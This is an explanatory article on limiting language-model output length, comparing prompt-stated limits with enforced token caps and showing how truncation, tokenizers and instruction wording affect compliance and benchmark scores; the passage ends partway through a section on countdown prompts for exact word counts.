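# Output-length limits for language models: stating them in the prompt, enforcing them by truncation, and how reliably models obey

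## Tokens, stated limits and enforced limits

People who use or test language models can limit the length of a reply in two ways. They can state a limit in the prompt ("use at most 200 tokens", "answer in one paragraph"), or they can set a maximum in the software that runs the model, which stops the reply at that length, even in the middle of a sentence. The two are easy to confuse because many people set both on the same request, but only the software limit guarantees a maximum length, since a model can exceed a limit stated in its prompt.

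The most obvious reason to limit output length is cost. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a word, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives that model's price as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A 1,000-token reply therefore costs two cents, and a million such replies cost $20,000. Longer replies also take longer to arrive, so Anthropic's *Reducing latency* recommends both asking for brevity and setting an enforced limit. OpenAI's help page on response length also gives relevance as a reason, since someone who wants a summary does not want an essay.

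Some limits exist only to catch accidents. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), which tested three models, reports that only 31 of 45,000 replies reached the enforced limit of 65,536 tokens, and that 25 of those 31 ended in an exactly repeating loop. Researchers also use limits to compare methods fairly at about the same reply length, since extra tokens can improve accuracy. *Length Value Model* (2026) does this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Near 200 tokens, its method of steering a model towards shorter output kept accuracy at about 63%, compared with 6% for a hard token limit.

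### How a reply gets written, and where it ends

Before a model can process a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. Each tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and GPT-4o's vocabulary has 200,019 entries.

The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 300-token reply therefore takes 300 runs.

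The model's vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the text. The software picks this token the same way it picks any other, then stops generating. The token becomes more probable where the text so far looks complete. Researchers in this field call a reply's length its natural length when the reply ends this way, with no limit in the prompt or the software.

The software that runs a model can easily count tokens, but the count does not appear in the text the model reads. The model does receive positional information with each token, from which a count could be derived, but no step turns it into a running total. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) treats it as established that current types of model cannot reliably keep an internal word count. It has the model write a numbered marker before every word, so that the count appears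 in the text. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) instead has the model write a short code, and an outside tool fills in the number of tokens so far.

*How Much is Left?* (2026) finds that models' internal states encode the remaining length of a reply. It records these states at every token of finished replies and trains a simple probe to predict from them how many tokens are still to come. The probe recovers something like an estimate of how far away the end is on the reply's current course, which is quite different from a running count that the model can compare with a limit in the prompt.

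### Why 200 tokens is not one length

Models use different tokenizers, which split the same text differently. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) ran the twelve-word sentence "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing." through several of them. It came to 15 tokens for GPT-4 and Llama 3, 16 for GPT-4o and Llama 4, and 18 for Llama 2. A 15-token limit would let GPT-4 finish the sentence but would stop Llama 2 three tokens short.

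The usual rule of thumb, which OpenAI repeats for English, is that 100 tokens make about 75 words, so 200 tokens make about 150. Roberts and colleagues call this an oversimplification. Over the 10,000 most frequent English words, the tokenizers of DeepSeek and Mistral averaged closer to 0.6 words per token, or 120 words for 200 tokens. For words drawn at random from a dictionary, the range was 0.35 to 0.45, or 70 to 90 words. Ordinary prose has more words per token than either figure because it constantly repeats the most common words, but a page dense with chemical names will not. For Claude and Gemini, the rule predicts too many tokens for common words.

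In the same study, essays had about 25% more characters per token than technical writing. For most kinds of text, the best and worst tokenizers differed by roughly 20 to 50%.

Language can matter more than all of these factors. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares aligned English and Hindi sentences and finds that GPT-4's tokenizer needs 4.78 times as many tokens for the Hindi, so 200 tokens of Hindi carry about as much as 42 tokens of English. GPT-4o's newer tokenizer lowers the ratio to 1.57, which raises the English equivalent to about 127 tokens. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) cites 2023 work by Petrov and colleagues that found ratios of up to fifteen between languages.

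Even an upgrade within one family of models can change how much text a token limit holds. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, that model's new tokenizer could turn the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. At the top of that range, a limit of 1,000 tokens holds only as much text as about 740 did previously. Users cannot always check token counts in advance on their own machines. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* left out Claude and Gemini because they lacked a public tokenizer. Users of those models depend on the counts that the provider returns.

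### The limit in the prompt and the limit in the software

A stated limit is a length limit written in the prompt. The tokenizer turns "at most 200 tokens" into tokens like the rest of the prompt, and these affect every probability the model computes afterwards. The output may follow a shorter plan, leave out an example, or reach the end-of-sequence token sooner, but none of these is guaranteed.

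A cap is a maximum number of output tokens that the software imposes. Providers have different names for the setting, but in each case the software checks the count after every token and stops generation at the maximum. Cutting off an unfinished reply this way is called truncation. The cap is not included in the prompt, so it cannot change what the model writes before the cutoff.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, shows this with one model, Qwen3-8B, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. Verma varied the cap and kept the prompts, model and scoring fixed. A cap of 8 tokens truncated every reply, and accuracy was 0.08%. A cap of 256 tokens truncated 59.2% of replies, and accuracy was 51.55%. A cap of 1,024 tokens truncated 0.2%, and accuracy was 93.18%. In these runs the software always took the most probable next token, so a reply under a small cap is the opening of the reply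 under a larger one, and the model could not write tighter solutions when space was short. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) uses the same fact to track the length at which an answer becomes complete.

A second case comes from *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026). A cap of 2,048 tokens on an unmodified 4-billion-parameter Qwen model truncated 93.3% of its replies to mathematics problems. Its replies averaged 2,018 tokens, and its average accuracy was 31.9%, down from 62.4% under a cap of about 8,000 tokens.

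A request can carry a stated limit, a cap, both or neither:

| What the user sets | What it can guarantee | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing about length, except that the reply stays within the model's own maximum output | A short reply, or one of any particular size |
| Stated limit only | Nothing strictly, though the reply normally runs to its own end | A reply within the limit |
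| Cap only | A reply no longer than the cap, in tokens | A finished reply, or one that fits its content to the space |
| Both | A reply no longer than the cap, in tokens | A finished reply, if the model overshoots the stated limit by enough to reach the cap |

When a limit is both stated and enforced, the stated limit is meant to make the model finish before it reaches the cap, which cuts off the output if the model runs over. An example on OpenAI's help page asks for a summary of about 80 words and sets a cap of 120 tokens. By the rule of thumb of 0.75 words per token, 80 words is about 107 tokens, which leaves a margin of about 13. At 0.6 words per token, the same summary would take about 133 tokens, and the cap would cut it off even though it was the length the user asked for.

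A change to the prompt can also conflict with the cap if it makes outputs longer and the cap stays the same. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* tests small models that choose bids in auctions. In one test, the prompt included an added instruction to list the expected profit of each option before answering. This made Qwen3-8B's lists too long for the cap, and the share of lost performance that the model recovered fell by 22 points. The cap had cut off the list in 61 of its 107 new errors.

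Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token budget that the user sets alongside the cap. Anthropic calls this budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". It counts as a stated limit because the service passes it to the model as a running countdown and the model may exceed it.

### At most, exactly, at least

A limit stated in the prompt can be a maximum, an exact length or a minimum. A cap can enforce only a maximum. If the prompt asks for exactly 500 words, a cap can stop a reply that runs too long but can't lengthen one that is too short. If the prompt asks for at least 500 words, a cap can't help and may cut the reply off too early. OpenAI says it offers no setting for a minimum number of tokens, so a user who wants a minimum has to state it in the prompt.

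The three kinds of request also differ in difficulty. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on all three, at lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, and scored their compliance from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 97.0 on "at most", 72.6 on "at least" and 49.1 on "exactly". On exact lengths, o3-mini scored highest, at 75.4, and 23 of the 26 models scored below 60.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The gap between exact lengths and one-sided limits comes from the task more than from any particular model's weakness, since a one-sided limit accepts a range of lengths instead of just one. High scores on "at most" requests can also be misleading, because a model that usually writes 300 words would stay under an 8,192-word limit even if the limit had no effect on its output. A useful test sets the limit below the length the model would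 otherwise write.

### When reasoning and answer share a cap

Many current models write a reasoning trace, in which they work through the problem, before they write the final answer. Providers often hide the trace, but it consists of output tokens, and users pay for them. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the trace can be from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long.

The reasoning trace and the answer usually share one cap. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes its cap as covering both, and users cannot switch the trace off on Claude Opus 5.5. Since the trace comes first, it can use up the whole cap and leave no tokens for the answer. OpenAI warns that a user may pay for a reply and receive no visible text, and suggests starting out by reserving at least 25,000 tokens for the trace and answer together.

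Verma produced this failure with Qwen3-8B. With reasoning switched on and a cap of 256 tokens, the reasoning trace averaged 256 tokens and the answer averaged zero. Accuracy was 8.4%, compared with 51.55% for the same model under the same cap without a separate trace.

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, with a shared cap of 512 tokens, a model was right 99.0% of the time when it finished on its own and 31.8% of the time when the cap truncated its output. Truncation probably does not account for all of that difference, because problems that need a long trace tend to be harder and the model would have missed some of them anyway.

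When the reasoning trace and the answer share a cap, the stated limit and the cap may also cover different text. A user who asks for 80 words presumably means an 80-word answer, but the cap counts the trace too. OpenAI's 80-word example uses GPT-5, a reasoning model, at its default reasoning setting, so the example's 120-token cap has to cover both the summary and any reasoning before it.

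## Choosing how large the limit should be

A cap that is too small cuts off useful outputs, while one that is too large lets a malfunctioning output run on at the user's expense. The right size depends on how much a particular model writes on a particular task, so finding it requires letting the model write freely on a sample of prompts and measuring the output lengths.

### The calibration procedure

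1. Run a sample of typical prompts with no stated limit and with a cap so high that almost no output reaches it.
2. Record the length of each output and whether it ended on its own.
3. Pick a cap that most of the recorded lengths fit under, and work out the truncation rate, which is the share of outputs that reach the cap.
4. Score the outputs under that cap and under larger ones. Raise the cap until the truncation rate is close to zero and the score stops moving.

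Verma recommends a similar procedure, with some precautions. The tester should decide in advance how far below the best score is acceptable, choose the smallest cap that meets that tolerance, and confirm it on prompts that weren't used to choose it. The tester should measure again whenever the model, prompt template, task or reasoning setting changes.

Suppose that ten outputs are 180, 210, 240, 260, 300, 340, 390, 450, 620 and 1,400 tokens long. Their median length is 320 tokens and their mean is 439.

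| Cap | Outputs truncated | Total tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 of 10 | 3,120 |
| 512 | 2 of 10 | 3,394 |
| 1,024 | 1 of 10 | 4,014 |
| 2,048 | 0 of 10 | 4,390 |

A cap at the mean length would truncate three of the ten outputs. Quadrupling the cap from 512 to 2,048 tokens adds only 29% to the tokens written, because eight of the ten outputs end before 512 tokens.

Ten outputs are too few to calibrate the cap. If 5% of all outputs were longer than the cap, a sample of ten would contain none of them about 60% of the time, while a sample of 100 would contain none less than 1% of the time.

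The truncation rate is also the most that truncation can change the score. Apart from random variation between runs, raising the cap changes only the outputs that the old cap cut off. If two of ten outputs are truncated, the score could be off by as much as 20 points. A tester who needs the score to within one point can stop raising the cap once it truncates fewer than 1% of outputs.

A tester can try every smaller cap using a single run under a high cap, by cutting the recorded outputs shorter and scoring them again. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* does this with three models that each answered 500 competition mathematics problems 30 times. Two are Nemotron models that write a reasoning trace, and the third is a Llama model that does not.

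| Model | Median length | 99th percentile | Correct answers lost at a cap of 8,192 | At 16,384 | At 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 463 | 2,039 | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 1,890 | 18,096 | 4.64% | 0.51% | 0.01% |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 2,249 | 22,804 | 7.33% | 1.19% | 0.03% |

On the same problems, a cap of 2,048 tokens would leave 99% of Llama's outputs complete but cut off more than half of Nemotron Super's. The reasoning models' 99th-percentile output length is also about ten times their median, compared with about four times for Llama, so a rule such as "twice the typical length" would suit them poorly. A high percentile is a better starting point, and Anthropic suggests the 99th for agent budgets.

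The same study illustrates why a tester should aim for a truncation rate close to zero but not insist on zero. Most of the outputs that reached its cap of 65,536 tokens had fallen into a loop, and a larger cap would not have helped them. They also took a long time to generate. Llama completed its first 14,989 requests in 31 minutes, and the last 11 took almost 40 minutes more. A fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, finished 4,354 outputs within twelve minutes and then slowed to about one a minute, and the researcher abandoned its run after three hours. Halving the cap would have lost only seven correct answers out of 45,000 outputs.

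### What happens to a score as the cap rises

Verma's full sweep with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, with the reasoning trace switched off, covered seven caps:

| Cap (tokens) | Outputs truncated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 1.36% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

The score of 0.08%, or one problem out of 1,319, is too low to be mistaken for the model's real ability. The score of 51.55% is more likely to mislead readers because it looks like an ordinary result for a mediocre model, and only the truncation rate next to it shows that the limit lowered the score.

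Nearly all of the improvement comes between 128 and 512 tokens. Raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 adds 1.14 points, or about 15 problems. A limit of 512 could be enough for a tester who can accept a loss of two points, but not for someone comparing two models that are a point apart.

To check whether accuracy had levelled off, Verma ran another sweep with limits up to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy was 93.25% at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and 93.18% at 4,096. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 changed seven final answers, none from wrong to right, and increased the average output by about 1%, from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens.

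These results apply only to the setting that Verma measured. With reasoning switched on, the score at 256 tokens was only 8.4%. *The Coupling Tax* finds that the 512-token cap, nearly sufficient without reasoning, is still far too small with it. At that cap, the model scored 93.1% without reasoning and 56.9% with it. The two settings drew level only at 2,048 tokens, where outputs averaged 744 tokens with reasoning and 153 without.

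### A 2,048-token cap on harder problems

A cap of 2,048 tokens is generous for GSM8K but not for competition mathematics. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, it halved the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B, with reasoning on, from 62.4% to 31.9%. The four benchmarks in that average did not suffer equally:

| Benchmark | Average length, 8,192 cap | Accuracy, 8,192 cap | Accuracy, 2,048 cap | Share of the score lost |
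|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,195 | 92.0% | 59.0% | 36% |
| AMC | 6,274 | 72.3% | 32.5% | 55% |
| OlympiadBench | 6,376 | 55.4% | 26.2% | 53% |
| AIME 2025 | 7,683 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 67% |

The model lost the smallest share of its score on the benchmark where it wrote the least, and the largest share where it wrote the most. The AIME scores come from only 30 problems, so the drop there is from nine correct answers to three.

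The researchers also trained two versions of the model to write more briefly. One averaged 1,886 tokens and scored 61.0%, and the other averaged 2,026 tokens and scored 62.3%. Both kept nearly all of the original model's accuracy, whereas capping the original model at about that length had halved it. The comparison isn't quite even, because the trained versions ran under the 8,192-token cap. Their AIME outputs averaged more than 2,048 tokens, so a 2,048-token cap would have cut some of them off. Still, most of these problems evidently don't require the 6,000 tokens that the original model used.

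The 62.4% baseline is probably too low as well. Outputs on AIME averaged 7,683 tokens under a cap of 8,192, so many of them must have ended at or near the cap. In a separate test in the same paper, a related 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 36.8% to 46.5% when the researchers doubled its context length (prompt and output combined) from 8K to 16K tokens. A tester following the calibration procedure would therefore have tried caps above 8,192 tokens.

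### Why truncation does not lower all scores evenly

A cap cuts off the longest outputs, which are often answers to the hardest problems. It can therefore change how models rank, whereas cutting off outputs at random would lower every model's score by a similar proportion and mostly leave rankings alone.

*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* provides good evidence of the link between long outputs and wrong answers. Nemotron Nano's correct answers had a median length of 1,833 tokens, and its wrong answers 9,924. For Nemotron Super, the medians were 2,184 and 12,265. The cap can't have caused this difference, because almost all of the outputs finished before reaching it. The most likely explanation is that hard problems lead to both long traces and wrong answers. If so, a larger cap will not make every truncated output correct.

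The link between difficulty and output length is stronger in some models than in others. *m2sv* (2026) tested models on matching maps to street-level photographs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote steadily longer traces as the items got harder, whereas two fine-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote about the same amount at every difficulty level. A tight cap would truncate Gemini's output on the hardest items first and would affect the Qwen versions more evenly across difficulty levels.

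*The Coupling Tax* gives a formula for the effect on a score. Let F be the share of outputs that finish under the cap, *a* the accuracy of those outputs, and *t* the accuracy of the truncated ones. Then:

accuracy = F × *a* + (1 − F) × *t*

For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and a cap of 512 tokens, F was 37.4%, *a* was 99.0% and *t* was 31.8%, so the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 56.9%. A tester can measure these three values in a small pilot. In 20 pilots of 50 problems each, estimates made this way differed from the full-test accuracy by about 3.5 points on average.

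The formula also shows why discarding the truncated outputs doesn't help. That would leave only the 37.4% that finished, mostly answers to the easy problems, and the reported accuracy would be 99.0%. The model's accuracy on the whole test was about 93% with a large enough limit.

Truncation can reverse the ranking of two models. With reasoning on and a cap of 512 tokens, *The Coupling Tax* measured scores of 56.9% for Qwen3-8B and 18.4% for the newer and larger Qwen3.5-27B. With reasoning off, the larger model scored higher, 95.5% to 93.1%. The larger model writes longer reasoning traces, and fewer than 1% of them fit under the cap.

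Models also differ in how well they answer from an unfinished reasoning trace. *Broken Chains* (2026) gave four models a fraction of their usual tokens on AIME problems. With 10% of the tokens, Grok scored 83%, while the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek scored zero. Gemini did worse with truncated reasoning (17%) than with no reasoning (67%).

Researchers need to check for truncation before comparing training methods or reasoning settings. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares models with reasoning on and off, and requires confirming that both settings produce answers at similar rates before comparing their accuracy. With reasoning on, about 9% of AIME outputs reached the limit even at 32,768 tokens, and models answered slightly less often than with reasoning off.

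*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) decided in advance that at least 90% of reasoning traces had to finish within a cap of 2,048 tokens in a trial of 300 questions. No combination of model and benchmark met this standard. The researchers kept the cap and continued the comparison, but presented the results only as descriptive. That was sensible because, in one test, 25.7% of outputs from one training method reached the cap, compared with 12.5% from the other. A difference in accuracy between the methods could therefore come from the training or from the truncation.

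### When a low score is a fair result

Whether a low score under a cap is fair depends on what the tester wants to know. If a service limits replies to 512 tokens, a test with the same cap measures how well the model would perform in that service. Truncated outputs count as failures because users would receive them truncated. If the tester instead wants to know whether the model can solve the problems, truncated outputs are not evidence that it can't.

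NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, covers test settings in general. It recommends judging all outputs by the same criteria but choosing the settings for generating them to suit the aim of the test. To learn what a model is capable of, an evaluator has to find conditions that bring out its best performance. An evaluator should imitate the conditions of a particular application to learn how useful the model is there.

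The error is usually accidental. Verma's companion book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes how it typically happens. A tester reuses a cap that was ample for models without reasoning, and the reasoning trace uses it up before the model answers. The scorer finds no answer and records a zero, and the tester reports the average as the model's accuracy.

A model's score under a tight limit can be far below its score with a larger one. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 54.4% on the four mathematics benchmarks when the prompt told it to think for at most 2,048 tokens. With a budget of about 8,000 tokens, it scored 88.0%, although its average output grew only from 1,586 to 2,581 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained to be brief, scored 62.7%. The 54.4% is useful to someone who has to work within the smaller budget, but it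 does not show that the Qwen model is better at mathematics, and the paper does not claim that it does. The two models' budgets were also unequal, since the Qwen model ran under an 8,192-token cap.

A cap alone also tends to underestimate what a model can do in a given number of tokens, because it only tests how far the model's usual output gets before the cutoff. The Qwen3-4B results suggest how large the difference can be. The model scored 31.9% when the cap cut off its usual output at 2,048 tokens, while versions that had learned to write about that much scored over 60%. A tester interested in performance within a tight limit should at least state the limit in the prompt as well as enforce it.

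### What to report with the score

Readers can judge a score under a cap only if they know how the cap affected it. Verma asks for four things with every accuracy figure:

- the cap
- the distribution of actual output lengths, preferably the median and some high percentiles
- the truncation rate
- the stopping conditions, meaning everything that could end an output, such as the end-of-sequence token, the cap, or a piece of text at which the software had instructions to stop

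In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Nemotron Nano had a cap of 65,536 tokens. Its median output length was 1,890 tokens, the 99th percentile was 18,096, and 9 in 15,000 outputs were truncated, so the cap had almost no effect on the model's 96.1% accuracy. For models that reason before answering, Verma also recommends counting the tokens of the trace and the answer separately where the format allows it, because a single total can hide that the trace left no room for the answer.

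A report should also explain how it scored truncated outputs, because papers do this differently. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* counted them all as wrong. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* used a forced ending, inserting a marker that makes the model answer from its unfinished reasoning. *The Coupling Tax* searched the truncated text for an answer and, if it found nothing better, took the last number. Without that search, its score of 56.9% for Qwen3-8B at 512 tokens would have been below 6%.

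## Wording the instruction

A stated limit can be as short as "be concise" or as long as a page of counting rules. The writer has to decide whether to give a number and, if so, which unit to use and whether to set a maximum, an exact length or a range. Models can follow two wordings of the same limit at very different rates.

### Words, sentences or tokens

For ordinary prose, words are the best default unit for a length limit. *BELLMAN* (Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper on shortening replies when servers are overloaded, reports that Llama, Gemma and GPT models followed limits stated in words significantly better than limits stated in tokens, but it gives no figures for the comparison.

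*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* does give figures, for three small models. The researchers asked for summaries of US government reports at 100 to 400 tokens, 100 to 400 words, or 5 to 30 sentences, and measured how far the summaries missed on average:

| Model | Token targets | Word targets | Sentence targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58 tokens | 71 words | 15.9 sentences |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 tokens | 61 words | 3.8 sentences |
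| Llama 3.1 8B | 109 tokens | 33 words | 2.9 sentences |

The targets averaged 250 tokens, 250 words or 17.5 sentences. Llama's typical miss was therefore about 43% of the target in tokens but only 13% in words. Qwen3-8B's was 21 to 24% in all three units. On short biographies, all three models came closer to word targets than to token targets. Word targets produced the smaller miss in four of the six comparisons, which is only a tendency, so it's worth trying both units on the model in question.

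A model can keep to a limit of ten sentences and still write far more than the user wanted, because the sentences can be any length. Stating the limit in tokens makes sense mainly when the user is limiting a reasoning trace, since its word count doesn't matter to readers. For everything else, the user can state the limit in words in the prompt and set the cap in tokens, with a margin for the conversion.

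### A maximum, an exact length or a range

A prompt can specify length in ways other than "at most", "exactly" and "at least". The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists several that researchers have tried on reasoning models. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another for summaries, in which the prompt states the length of the source and how much to keep.

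| Kind of request | Example |
|---|---|
| General brevity | "Be concise" |
| Maximum for the whole output | "use less than 50 tokens" |
| Maximum for each reasoning step | "5 words at most" |
| Exact length | "summarize in exactly 300 words" |
| Range | "answer in 8 to 12 words" |
| Amount to keep | "the text has 40 tokens; keep 18" |

If an exact length isn't necessary, asking for a range makes models much more likely to comply. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 short factual or explanatory questions. On average, six models complied 47% of the time when told to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and 89% of the time when told to use 8 to 12 words.

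The word "exactly" can still help someone who only needs an approximate length. Reddy and colleagues tested this with summaries of 100 technical papers. Each model wrote ten summaries of each paper at every target length from 100 to 1,000 words, in steps of 50. In the first round, the instruction was "summarize in N words". Within a model family, the larger models generally came closer to the target. GPT-4o came closest overall, followed by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

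Of three wordings tried on Gemma 3 27B, "summarize in exactly N words" followed the requested length most closely. Adding "exactly" made a significant difference, and most of the summaries came close to the target. The test covered only one model and one task, and the curves show median lengths, which don't establish how often Gemma hit the exact number. The result does suggest that someone who wants about 300 words should ask for exactly 300.

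### A number or "be concise"

Asking for brevity without giving a number shortens the output, but the user can't control by how much. Reddy and colleagues found that adding a request to be "concise" to their summary prompts could cut the length a great deal. The shorter summaries were about as similar in content to a typical unrestricted summary as other unrestricted summaries were. However, the researchers wanted to make small cuts when servers were slightly busy and larger ones when they were very busy, and "concise" offered only one setting.

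One solution is to calculate a word count for each request. A small separate model predicts how many words the summary would normally have. The software cuts that number by 5% to 20%, depending on the load, and puts the result in the prompt as the exact length required. In a simulated rush of requests, the median cut was 8%, and the time to complete a request fell by up to a factor of eight.

An 8% cut is also smaller than the normal variation between runs. When Gemma summarised the same paper 100 times with no limit, most summaries were between about 25% shorter and 38% longer than the median length. A user who asks for "a bit shorter" would struggle to tell from a single reply whether the instruction had worked.

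"Be concise" is enough when the aim is to save tokens and any reasonable length will do. A numerical limit is better when the text has to fit a space or when a tester wants to check compliance, since "concise" doesn't specify a length.

### Sentences that mean the same thing

The main experiment of Zhan and colleagues held the question, the target length and the scoring fixed and changed only the sentence that stated the limit. It covered thirteen models, with three replies to each prompt. The main results leave out two Gemini models, whose recorded replies were so short in every condition that the wording made little difference, possibly because of a fault in how the software collected them. These are the averages for the other eleven:

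| Wording | Replies with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

The six wordings averaged 42.5%, and the worst scored 28.9%. A second set, which relied more on "avoid" and "except", averaged 32.0%. In that set, the plain instruction scored 49.2% and the worst wording, "Use no word count except N", scored 18.7%. The spread is more informative than the averages, which depend on which odd phrasings the researchers chose to include.

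The top line of the table is a double negative, so the results don't show that models handle negatives badly in general. Zhan and colleagues also tried two positive sentences on nine of the models. "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" scored 48.2%, and "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7%, compared with 54.9% for the plain instruction on the same models. The second sentence contains no negative but still scored 18 points below the plain instruction, perhaps because the number comes at the end. When the researchers replaced the length limit with a rule about data format, the "avoid" wording did best.

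Confusing wording doesn't explain the gaps either. Five people judged what the sentences required, and all five agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" meant exactly N words. Models still complied with it 12 points less often than with the plain version.

Individual models' scores changed much more than the averages. With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 54.7% to 4.7%, while the larger Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 82.3% to 79.0%. But with "Use no word count except N", Opus fell from 80.7% to 24.0%. That wording also changed which model ranked first and reversed 24% of the pairwise rankings. Comparing models with a single phrasing may therefore partly measure how well each model follows that phrasing. Testing several phrasings and reporting both the average and worst scores would show how much the wording matters.

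For the 8-to-12-word range, the average over three wordings was 85.3% and the worst was 80.6%, so an easier target also makes the wording less important. All of these targets were very short. The experiment did not test whether the same wordings would differ as much at 500 words, where a one-word miss, counted as a failure here, would hardly matter.

The practical advice is simple enough. Use a short positive sentence with the number near the front, such as "Answer using exactly 50 words".

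### A separate budget for each problem

With step-by-step reasoning, a single number for all problems is awkward, since some need two lines of working and others need two pages. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, proposed a method called TALE that has the model choose the number. In its prompt-only form, the method makes two requests:

1. The first request contains the problem and asks the model to "estimate the minimum number of tokens required" for a complete and accurate response.
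2. The second repeats the problem and adds "Let's think step by step and use less than 26 tokens", with the model's own estimate in place of 26.

The 26 comes from one of their examples, which asks how long a ship takes to return at 30 miles per hour after sailing out from 1 to 4 PM at 50. Without a limit, GPT-4o-mini used 271 tokens to reach the right answer, five hours. When the prompt gave the model's own estimate of 26 tokens as a limit, it used 68. That was more than twice the limit but still saved three quarters of the tokens, so the number served more as a push towards brevity than as a limit.

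Across six sets of mathematics problems, the method cut GPT-4o-mini's average output from 461 to 149 tokens, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%. Accuracy rose from 81.4% to 84.5% on GSM8K but fell from 78% to 70% on college-level problems. The model's estimates tended to be low for hard problems. In one test, doubling them raised accuracy from 67.3% to 72.7% and average output from 211 to 280 tokens.

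These results are for 2024 models, and a later test gives a reason for caution. In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested TALE and the prompt that allows five words per step against using no length instruction. Both prompts lowered accuracy on problems for which GPT-OSS-120B normally wrote more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had no particular reason to tune TALE, but the result fits the drop that Han and colleagues saw on their own hardest problems. A per-problem budget looks like a reasonable way to save tokens on easy and medium problems but a risky one on hard problems.

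### When the stated number is too small

Han and colleagues also looked for the smallest budget that would work for a given problem, by repeatedly cutting it and watching the output. On some problems, the output shrank at first and then grew again. Their main example adds up the hours of a week's after-work activities:

| Instruction | Tokens written |
|---|---|
| No limit | 258 |
| "use less than 50 tokens" | 86 |
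| "use less than 10 tokens" | 157 |

All three answers were correct. Reducing the stated limit from 50 tokens to 10 nearly doubled the output. Han and colleagues call this "token elasticity" and suggest that the model stops following a limit it can't meet and writes at greater length again. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Even with the 10-token limit, the output was well below the 258 tokens produced without a limit.

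The effect is also hard to find in averages, including their own. In an appendix, they set the budget as a fraction of what the model would use without one:

| Stated budget, as a share of the usual output | Average tokens written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The full amount | 654 | 76.9% |
| 1/4 | 245 | 75.8% |
| 1/16 | 222 | 75.8% |
| 1/32 | 223 | 69.2% |

Here the output levels off instead of growing again. Halving the budget from 1/16 to 1/32 did not shorten the output and lowered accuracy by more than six points. Verma found a similar pattern in November 2026 with Qwen3-8B. Requests for 1,024, 512 and 256 tokens of thinking produced averages of 735, 667 and 433 tokens. The model exceeded the two smaller limits, but its output kept shrinking. Verma didn't test limits below 256 tokens, so these results don't rule out a rebound at extremely small limits.

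On this evidence, an unrealistically low token limit can lengthen the output on individual problems, but more consistently it stops saving tokens and reduces accuracy. Someone who wants 50 tokens is better off asking for 50 than for 10.

### Making the model count

For some purposes, close is not good enough. A form field may accept exactly 50 words. The countdown prompt that Xie and Lee describe in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, with its numbered marker before every word, suits such cases. The prompt states the target and adds a page of rules, an example and a list of typical mistakes. The core of it is a procedure:

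1. Write a marker containing the target number, followed immediately by one word.
2. Write the next number down, followed by the next word, and so on to 1.
3. After the word numbered 1, write a marker containing 0 and stop.

A six-word answer would look like this:

`<6>Tides <5>follow <4>the <3>Moon's <2>steady <1>pull. <0>`

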